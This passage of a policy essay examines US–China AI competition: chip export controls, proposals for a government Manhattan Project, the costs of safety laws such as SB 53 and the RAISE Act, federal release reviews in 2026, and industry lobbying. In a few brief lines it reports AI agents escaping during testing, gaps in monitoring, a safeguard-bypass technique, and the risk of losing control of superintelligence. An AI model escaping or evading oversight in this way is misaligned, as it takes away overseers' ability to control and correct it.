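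Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling to China, which provided 20 to 25% of its revenue before the controls. The bigger problem with its argument is that Beijing can refuse to become dependent on American chips. China was subsidizing its chip industry for years before 2022, although Chan says the controls made it try much harder. IFP expects Beijing to keep reserving part of the market for Chinese chips, whatever Washington allows companies to sell there. Chinese factories can't meet the demand, so American chips would add to China's supply without displacing many of Huawei's.

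By January 2026 Chinese customers had reportedly ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips. IFP reports that Nvidia made about 250,000 new ones, stopped production in early March while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, and said later that month that it would restart because approvals had come through. But AsiaOne reported that in November Treasury Secretary Bessent described "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" and said China was trying to build its own chips.

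McGuire thought Beijing was probably rejecting the H20 to get permission to buy something better. The small number of H200 orders counts against that, unless the American conditions put buyers off. Forkast says the conditions made the market commercially untenable for Nvidia's most advanced chips. It also reports a forecast that Chinese production will exceed demand by 2028. Epoch's estimates make this hard to believe unless Chinese demand stays far below American demand. Epoch estimates that Huawei's output in 2030 will be only 12 to 18% of Nvidia's in 2028, even with very optimistic assumptions about memory.

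### What the controls do to cooperation

The controls could give Washington something to trade, since Beijing wants relief and might accept limits on frontier AI to get it. But Washington kept the controls out of the September talks and tightened them in November. If the United States will never relax the controls, it can't trade them for an agreement, though they may still slow China down.

Export controls also make American appeals for safety harder to believe. Morrison Foerster says the controls are meant to limit Chinese companies' access to computing power for frontier models with military and civilian uses, and McGuire says the aim is to maximize the American advantage. Chinese officials can reasonably call that containment, even when the person asking China to slow down is mainly worried about safety.

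This has not prevented narrower agreements. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the November rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes fresh friction over chips, yet the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement does not affect who has more computing power. A joint slowdown would affect it, because China would be agreeing to limits while it was behind, and Beijing would very likely bring up the export controls.

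The November rule could also push some governments closer to Beijing by making them seek Washington's approval for chips. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there. Indonesia and Brazil had already joined China's new AI organization that year.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which the United States would sell China chips about as good as China's own and cap the quantity, to keep a fixed advantage in computing power rather than the largest possible one. Washington could then raise or lower the cap in response to China's actions on AI safety. Washington would need good estimates of Chinese production, and China might still refuse to buy. But a cap would give American negotiators something to offer without giving up the lead.

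## Proposals for a government Manhattan Project

Export controls slow China down but leave competing companies in control of American frontier AI. Some people who want the United States to stay ahead think the government should take charge of developing it, or at least pay for it, as it did with the atomic bomb.

### A merged lab at a secure site

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he compared letting a startup build superintelligence to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expected officials to do little until something frightened them, such as an AI that helped a novice make a biological weapon, or proof that Chinese spies were inside American labs. He thought they would then move very fast, as governments did when Covid-19 spread in March 2020.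 He presented this mainly as a forecast, but he also called the project the only sane option.

The leading labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. Their relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. The government would guard the data centers and decide how to use the model. Once the danger had passed, companies could develop civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its bomber technology to build the 707 airliner.

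Aschenbrenner thought the head of a private lab with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government, and he put more trust in courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders. He suggested that the Senate confirm the key officials of a government AI project, because Congress and even the vice president had not known about the atomic bomb project.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all the frontier labs as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", but it also warns that setting up and securing a national project would not be easy.

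*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that most military technologies never needed a Manhattan Project. If AI becomes part of thousands of products, a government can protect its secret weapons without controlling the whole AI industry. Full control makes more sense if AI development depends on one step that a rival cannot reproduce. For the atomic bomb, that step was making enriched uranium or plutonium. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably computing power, which export controls already target without a government takeover of the labs.

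### What the commission asked for

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a 12-member body that reports to Congress on the security effects of economic ties with China, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, which the members approved unanimously. The commission defined AGI as including systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most researchers call superintelligence.

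The US-China commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked for a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority, which requires suppliers to fill a project's orders before any others. The recommendation does not mention a merged lab, a secure site or research on controlling AGI. Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) quotes commissioner Michael Kuiken as saying that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and that "we sort of left that to the executive branch".

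This is much closer to a subsidy than to Aschenbrenner's project. It could speed up American labs while they kept competing with each other, and it would not necessarily make their models harder to steal.

Critics objected that the commission was calling for a race without showing that China was in one. According to the AI findings in USCC's summary, the United States leads in models, cloud computing and advanced chips, and China is investing in AI for its economy and armed forces. The findings do not mention AGI. Kuiken argued that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI and that the United States had to get there first. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the military software company Palantir, argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. That may be true, but being first to exploit a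 technology is different from being first to invent it. China's policy of spreading AI through its economy fits Helberg's argument at least as well as a crash program does.

Later reports make it hard to tell whether the commission still wants the project. In 2025 it put a priority recommendation, about the race in AI and other advanced technologies, in a classified annex, according to Lokmat Times' *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* devotes a chapter to China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to model weights.

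### The safety case for a single project

People worried mainly about accidents might also want a national project, because no single lab can use the national lead to slow down while the others carry on. Aschenbrenner feared that competition would push all the labs to race through the most dangerous period. A single project could delay a training run by three months if its safety tests looked worrying. He thought regulation would be too slow when the situation was changing every week.

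A merger with government backing could also get around the antitrust problem that Benton raised. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, having fewer teams usually makes the race safer, which gives some support to merging. But if China responded to an American project with its own, the remaining race could be closer and more hostile, which raises the danger in the same model.

The safety case also assumes that the government would be careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Aschenbrenner was not confident that a government project would be competent, but he thought startups would be worse.

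Secrecy would make mistakes harder to correct. In 2026 the public learned about escaped agents and gaps in monitoring from company reports, outside reviewers and people who had resigned. Staff on a classified project could go to prison for revealing similar problems. Requiring security clearances would also exclude many researchers at American labs, because they are foreign nationals and the United States generally grants clearances only to citizens.

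### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for starting such a project are also reasons not to. They accept two assumptions that racing depends on: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to protect their survival. They argue that a race would be extremely dangerous if both assumptions were true. They do not try to show that superintelligence is near or that it would be hard to control.

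China would have a strong reason to stop an American project before it succeeded. A decisive advantage would have to be able to defeat China's nuclear deterrent, so Beijing would see the project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centers or chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, betting that the war would stay limited. China might not attack if it did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know how far the project had got, or expected to win the race itself. Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States should not take comfort in any of these possibilities. If China did not understand superintelligence, there would be no race to win. A project of this size would be very hard to hide. If China expected to win, it would have to be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

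Better security would not solve the problem, because China would keep up if its spies could still steal the project's model and would have more reason to attack if they could not.

The United States could also lose control of an AI it built to protect democracy from China. For one state to overpower all the others before they could respond, its AI would probably have to improve extremely quickly. Researchers would then have very little time to adapt their methods for controlling it, and the system would be strong enough to defeat every army. Even if they kept control of it, the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over other Americans, which could make a coup much easier.

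Because of these dangers, Katzke and Futerman see the race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Their argument concerns a race to superintelligence, and they accept that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without joining such a race.

### How well the trap holds

The risk of war is probably the least certain part, because leaders may not believe the forecasts and would hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed rival. Rendall and colleagues share these doubts but think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. Some strategists, including Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, would use the threat of sabotage to deter both sides from racing.

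The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. If he is right, China has less reason to attack an American project, but the United States also has less reason to start one. This supports Katzke and Futerman's main point, that the same assumption about superintelligence's military power makes such a project both attractive and dangerous.

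Some critics of the project are too quick to dismiss the possibility that China has not yet understood the stakes. A supporter could want to start now in the hope of finishing before China does understand them.

One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples provides the best answer to the trap. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, an outcome it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about national survival will build it, because a 10% risk is better than a 20% one. The trap argument shows that a race is worse than an agreement that both sides keep, but not that it is worse than stopping alone.

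Small changes to the example reverse the result. Building would be riskier than holding back if the project also carried more than about an 11% chance of a ruinous war, or if an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence to less than 10%.

The assumption of a decisive advantage makes racing more dangerous, but it also makes racing more tempting and a joint pause harder to sustain in the model by Roussel and colleagues. In that model, a race is the only stable outcome when the rivals are nearly level and do not consider a disaster bad enough to deter them.

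Someone could therefore accept most of the argument and still want a project in case talks with China failed. But Beijing could see a backup project as an attempt to race ahead, and starting one could make the talks fail. Preparations that are useful whether or not the talks succeed, such as protecting the labs from spies, would be easier to defend.

### The original project

Fear of a German bomb started the original Manhattan Project. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build one. Officials responded slowly. Aschenbrenner notes that Enrico Fermi, who would later build the first nuclear reactor, got only $6,000 for his early research, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941. It cost about $2 billion and employed some 130,000 people at its peak.

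Germany was never close to a bomb. In 1942 its army gave up control of the research because it did not expect a weapon in time to affect the war, and German scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Americans got good evidence of this only in November 1944, when an intelligence mission called Alsos found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg.

Work on the American bomb continued anyway. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the project because he feared what Germany would do with a bomb. He later recalled hearing Leslie Groves, the general in charge, say in 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its effort, and left. He is the only scientist known to have quit the project on moral grounds before the first test, which took place two months after Germany surrendered. He wrote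 that many of his colleagues stayed because they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work.

American leaders had good reason to start the Manhattan Project, given what they knew. It is harder to defend how little they reconsidered it once that reason had gone. An AI project could also continue after its original reason had gone, because the people running it would have budgets, careers and a new rival to point to. Anyone proposing one should say in advance what evidence about China would lead them to stop it.

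The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Germany but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, passed secrets to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet scientists still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, but a spy who copied an AI model's weights would have the finished product and would need only enough chips to run it.

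The physicists could also rule out the worst outcome some of them had feared, that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Calculations showed that the atmosphere would not ignite, but nobody knows how to do a similar calculation for superintelligence.

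### The Genesis Mission

The US government built the atomic bomb almost from nothing, whereas an AI project would mostly take over work that companies already do. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, which is about a twentieth of the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026. The government has so far chosen to work with the companies.

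On November 24, 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which the order calls "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". In practice, the mission is a program for using AI in science. The Department of Energy is supposed to connect its supercomputers to the government's scientific data, train models on that data, and use AI agents and robotic laboratories to speed up research in fields including nuclear fusion, critical materials, biotechnology and semiconductors. The department wants to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

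| | Aschenbrenner's project | The commission's proposal | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Superintelligence | AGI | Faster scientific research |
| **Role of the labs** | Merge into one project | Work under government contracts | Help as separate companies |
| **Money** | Trillions of dollars from Congress | Multiyear funding, with no amount given | No new money in the order itself |
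| **Control of the best models** | Government | Not specified | The labs |

In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. None of these companies had to hand over its best model or pool its chips with competitors, and the government would not be in charge of frontier AI even if the project fully succeeded. The order gave the department 270 days, until August 2026, to show that its new platform could work on at least one scientific problem.

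In late 2026 the leading labs were still separate companies competing to release better models, and the government's main power over them was its influence on those releases. Aschenbrenner expected the government project to begin between late 2026 and 2028, so it is too early to say he was wrong. But the Genesis Mission is not an early version of that project, because it gives the labs another partner while leaving them free to race each other.

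## Whether safety rules at home help foreign rivals

Even if American labs remain separate companies, governments can make them more careful by passing rules. The usual objection is that China would benefit. In May 2026 Trump cancelled an executive order on AI testing hours before he was due to sign it. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026).

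The objection is that a safety rule binds American developers but not Chinese ones. It slows the Americans, so less careful developers gain on them, and the world may end up less safe than without the rule. A rule could set American developers back by delaying releases, slowing research, costing money or driving companies abroad, and these effects differ greatly in size.

### What a rule costs in months

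Suppose an American lab is seven months ahead of its closest Chinese rival, and a new rule makes it wait 30 days before each release while the government tests the model. Customers get every model a month late, so the lead in released models falls to about six months. The next model is also one month late, not two, because the lab kept working during the first review.

Now suppose a rule slows the lab's research by 10%, perhaps because staff need approval for every large experiment. In two years the lab makes as much progress as it would otherwise have made in 21.6 months. It has lost 2.4 months of its lead, and the loss keeps growing.

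| Time under the rule | Lead with a 30-day review | Lead with research slowed by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 5.8 months |
| 2 years | 6 months | 4.6 months |
| 4 years | 6 months | 2.2 months |

As with a voluntary pause, both losses would be smaller if the rival learned partly by copying American models.

A review before release can also slow research if the lab may not use the model itself while it waits. This will matter more as AI does more of the research. Amodei proposes letting the government block internal use, and such a block would therefore shrink the lead more than a release review of the same length. It would also address a danger that can arise before a release review, since OpenAI's agents broke out while the company was still testing them.

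The cost of safety rules matters much less to the biggest labs. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a company might spend $25 million a year testing for dangerous abilities, about a thousandth of what it might cost to train GPT-6. People at AI labs told the blogger that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1% of training costs. The essay allows another 1% for future rules on outside audits and chip tracking. A tenfold American advantage in computing power would then shrink to about 9.8 times. The essay equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so if the lead grows with the logarithm of that advantage, the rules would shorten it by three to six days.

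Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that this argument holds only under some assumptions about how fast AI improves, how quickly China catches up and how much rules slow developers. That objection is fair, since the 1% is an educated guess. But even if the rules added 20% to training costs, the same calculation gives a loss of only one to two months.

A frontier lab would gain little by moving abroad. A lab that moved to China would face American chip controls, and one that moved elsewhere would still want to sell its models in the United States and Europe.

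### What the laws require

California's SB 1047 was the most demanding of the American state bills. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers would have needed safety procedures before training, a way to shut the model down, and yearly audits. Because some of these duties began before training, the bill could have slowed research as well as releases.

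Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, which did not mention China, Newsom (2024) worried about curtailing innovation but objected mainly that the bill regulated models by size instead of by risk. He wrote that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

A year later he signed SB 53, which requires much less. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

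These duties do not force a developer to delay a new model, because it can publish the required report on the day of release and does not need the state's approval. The legislature noted that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, so they were already spending much of what compliance costs. The law covers about five to eight companies, by Brookings' count.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment narrowed the group of large developers with extra duties by using revenue instead of computing power to define it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, and a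 new state office can write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office's power to add rules makes the law's future cost harder to predict.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers, with extra duties for those with high revenue |
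| **Main duties** | Precautions before training, ability to shut down, yearly audits | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models | Much the same as SB 53 |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| **Penalties** | Not applicable | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $3 million for repeat violations |

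The penalty figures come from a Future of Privacy Forum (2026) comparison published before New York's amendment. The penalties are tiny compared with the cost of a frontier model, so a company that cared only about the fine could afford to break either law.

The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect their models from theft. It applies to any company that sells in the EU, including Chinese ones, so the objection that only domestic companies bear the cost of complying doesn't fit it well.

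Estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act vary widely. The Future Society, which was arguing for stricter rules, put it at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a general-purpose model, even under the strictest version then proposed (*EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis*, 2023). *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites older estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems, or as much as 17% of development costs. An AEI article on AI legislation calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". Both percentages may be reasonable, because €400,000 is a large expense for a small company but a negligible one for a frontier lab.

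Some of the most striking figures are about laws other than frontier AI safety rules. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with Europe's Digital Markets Act, a competition law. An article in Fortune (2026) cites research in which tripling a startup's fixed compliance costs turned a 13% profit margin into a 7% loss. Its example is a three-person team building a tool to screen job applicants, which SB 53 would not cover.

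Competition with China is a stronger argument against rules on everyday uses of AI. China's strategy depends on widespread adoption. Colorado's law requires yearly impact assessments from schools and businesses that use AI to make decisions, and the Astral Codex Ten essay argues that laws like it could slow adoption in the United States. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, due in August 2026, until as late as December 2027 for many uses. It did not propose postponing the main duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

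### Federal control over releases

The order that Trump cancelled in May would have given the government up to 90 days of access to a new model. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). On June 2, Trump signed a version with 30 days.

Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones are "covered". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The public may wait longer than 30 days because those partners get the model first. The order states that it does not authorize a mandatory licensing system.

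Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, ordering Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. This was the first time the US government had extended export controls in this way, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by shutting both models off for everyone.

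Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards. It replied that the technique had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the department's letter gave no details that outsiders could weigh against Anthropic's account. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic restored global access to Fable on July 1.

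The ban lasted 19 days, less than the 30-day review in the example, but it may have done more damage per day. It applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it could slow research as well as sales. Unlike a fixed review, which a company can plan for, the ban came without warning on a Friday evening and took effect at once, after customers had begun to rely on the models.

OpenAI avoided a similar order by agreeing to a delay. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The broad release followed 13 days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

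The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that companies can hardly refuse voluntary testing after what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it. The center warns that officials could use such a secret system to favor some companies or political allies. Outsiders also can't tell how long each review took, so it is hard to measure how much the reviews reduce the US lead.

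The accord that Trump and six companies signed on September 29 is instead a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Companies face no penalty for missing the deadlines (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Hiring an auditor need not delay a company's work, but it may not make the company much safer if the company can ignore the auditor.

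### Did the United States lose any of its lead?

RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, warned in late June that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals win. TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026) reported the same fear, pointing to cheap Chinese open-weight models that American companies could use instead.

No published measurement shows that the June restrictions reduced the United States' lead. Chinese models got closer during 2026, but the comparisons don't suggest that the restrictions were the cause. By Raschka's dates, the American models that Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro matched came out in about April and September, so neither gap he measured depends directly on a release that the government held up in June. However, an unpublished review could have delayed the September model, and any delay would shorten Raschka's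 gap for that model by the same number of days, even if American research had not slowed.

American companies may have lost customers because of the restrictions, a loss that a measure of capability would not show. A business that switched to a Chinese model while Fable was unavailable might not switch back.

### China regulates its labs too

Chinese developers have for years faced stricter rules on releases than American developers. Sheehan, a specialist on China at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI since 2021. The most important, from 2023, requires companies to register generative models with the government and test them before offering them to the public. A company has to ask its model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and the model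 has to answer at least 90% of them "correctly". Companies must also screen their training data.

At first some Chinese companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Even so, Chinese models went from far behind to competitive over the next two years. Sheehan doesn't credit the rules for this. He thinks talent, capital and computing power matter much more than regulation, and that China limited the damage from its rules by keeping them narrow and revising them often.

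China's experience shows that a country can catch up despite heavy rules on releases, though it might have caught up sooner without them. It also fits the worked example, because companies could keep doing research while they waited for approval. It is weaker evidence about rules that slow research, because China's rules mostly do not slow it.

China's rules also do little about the dangers that worry supporters of a slowdown. Their main purpose is to control what the public reads, although newer ones cover labels on AI-generated content, psychological harm to users and job losses. They do not limit the capability of the models that labs train, and a lab can use a model internally without registering it. A model can pass the political test and still help a hacker, as DeepSeek's R1-0528 did in CAISI's tests. American critics of regulation are wrong if they think Chinese labs are unregulated,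 but they may be right that those labs face little pressure to prevent a loss of control.

### Rules that could protect a lead

A safety rule can also make a lead last longer. Stolen weights could erase a seven-month lead overnight, so a rule that delayed development by one month would still lengthen the lead on average if it cut the chance of such a theft by more than about 14 percentage points. A rule that caused a delay of only three to six days would need to cut that chance by 1.5 to 3 points.

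SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models, and the Astral Codex Ten essay calls the law the strictest existing AI cybersecurity regulation. But the law lets each company choose its own protections and sets no minimum standard, so it may not change the behavior of a lab with weak security. The essay also supports devices that report a chip's location, which could help verify a future slowdown and would make chip smuggling harder in the meantime.

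The essay's other argument is that modest rules now could prevent much harsher ones after a disaster, when a frightened government might restrict AI the way it restricted aviation after the September 11 attacks. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is, but the 19-day ban on Anthropic's models shows how quickly even an administration hostile to regulation can act when alarmed.

Rules may also get cheaper to follow. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that future AI systems could do much of the compliance work, which would weaken the trade-off between safety and competitiveness. This would help with paperwork and some testing, but it would not shorten a fixed waiting period. Regulators would also need a way to check a safety report that an AI had written about itself.

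Trust could help American companies sell their models. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wants mandatory testing, argues in *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* that safer models would spread faster through the economy, and Sheehan agrees that checking companies' claims could increase public confidence. The effect probably depends on how a government regulates. Foreign customers who lost Fable overnight, for reasons nobody published, had little reason to trust American AI more. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it does so through a transparent process set out in law.

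## The China argument in industry lobbying

Long before Trump cancelled his order on AI testing, AI companies and their investors were warning that regulation would help China. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would come to dominate it. He wanted American companies to build it as fast as they could. He and Ben Horowitz, his co-founder at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, later gave $25 million each to a political group that wants lighter rules, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

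Much of what officials hear about staying ahead of hostile states comes from companies that want something from the government, so it helps to look at what those companies ask for.

### OpenAI's five requests

In early 2025 the White House asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan and received more than 8,700, according to TechTarget. In OpenAI's submission, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, wrote that the CCP was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. He made five sets of proposals and used China to justify all of them.

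- **State laws:** Lehane counted 781 AI bills proposed in the states that year. He wanted companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government to be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models. States can enforce such rules more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, he argued, so China would benefit.
- **Copyright:** He wanted training on copyrighted work to count as fair use, which requires no permission or payment. If Chinese developers could use everything and American ones could not, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".
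- **Exports:** The government should keep strict chip controls on China and help American companies sell AI almost everywhere else.
- **Infrastructure:** He asked for tax credits, loans and government purchase guarantees, and for faster permits for data centers and power lines.
- **Government use:** Federal agencies should buy AI sooner, because their security approval took 12 to 18 months.

Most of this would cut OpenAI's costs or increase its sales. Some of it would probably also help the United States compete, since data centers need power. The copyright claim is the weakest. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* called it absurd to suggest that America would immediately lose if OpenAI had to license data. Licensing is mainly a cost. By the Astral Codex Ten calculation, even a 20% increase in training costs would shorten the US lead by only a month or two. A licensing requirement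 would hurt more if many owners refused to license at any price, but Lehane did not estimate how much.

Two months later Altman testified at a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), he said he wanted American-led AI to prevail over "authoritarian" AI, but he did not name China or ask Congress to block any law. In person he went further, saying that American AI must not be "slowed down" by ill-considered regulation (Fortune, 2025). According to a news report quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* (thezvi), he also said it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a model's release. In 2023 he had told the Senate that the government should consider licensing powerful models.

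The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, opened the hearing by saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and promised a bill to prevent "needless state overregulation", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Afterwards, he said that all four executives who testified had agreed that heavy-handed regulation would be disastrous, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

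### The attempt to block state laws

Later that month, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Cruz championed a version that used federal broadband money to pressure states. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

The opposition was less solid than the vote suggests. A compromise had collapsed shortly before, and Cruz himself voted with the majority once the provision was lost. Still, the argument that the US needed to beat China did not save the provision, even in a Republican-controlled Senate. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the effort to remove it, worried that states could not protect children and artists from technology companies. Someone can agree that China is a threat and still think those protections matter more.

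The industry tried again later in the year and failed again, according to NOTUS. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also described a race with adversaries and said American companies had to be free of cumbersome rules to win it. But a president can't cancel state laws, and Lehane had acknowledged in a footnote that overriding them would take an act of Congress. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for such an act, and the industry was still campaigning for one in November.

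The China argument has been more successful with the president than with Congress. Trump used it when he cancelled the testing order in May 2026. That doesn't show lobbyists persuaded him, because he had been talking about beating China for years.

### What Leading the Future told voters

The industry also tried to change who sits in Congress through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they work independently of the candidates. The largest in AI, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. In its launch statement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the group promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

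The group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Newsio (2025) reported that the group's leaders said the act would "open the door for China". One donor, Joe Lonsdale, accused Bores of wanting to "make us lose to China", according to Common Dreams.

Voters mostly saw other messages. An early advertisement against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to NPR (2026). CNN reported that the network's ad supporting Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, was about investing in American technology to beat China but never mentioned AI.

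Other ads left out both subjects. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded one ad that called Gober a "MAGA warrior" and another that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA". The rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, also ran ads that praised or criticized Trump depending on the audience.

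Nobody seems to have systematically counted how often AI lobbyists use the China argument, and Koltai's analysis was not designed to. But these examples suggest that Leading the Future used it more with politicians and reporters than with voters. If its strategists had thought fear of China would win elections, they would probably have put it in more of the ads.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
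|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Light regulation under one federal law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| **Main backers** | $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | $40 million from Anthropic to an affiliated nonprofit |
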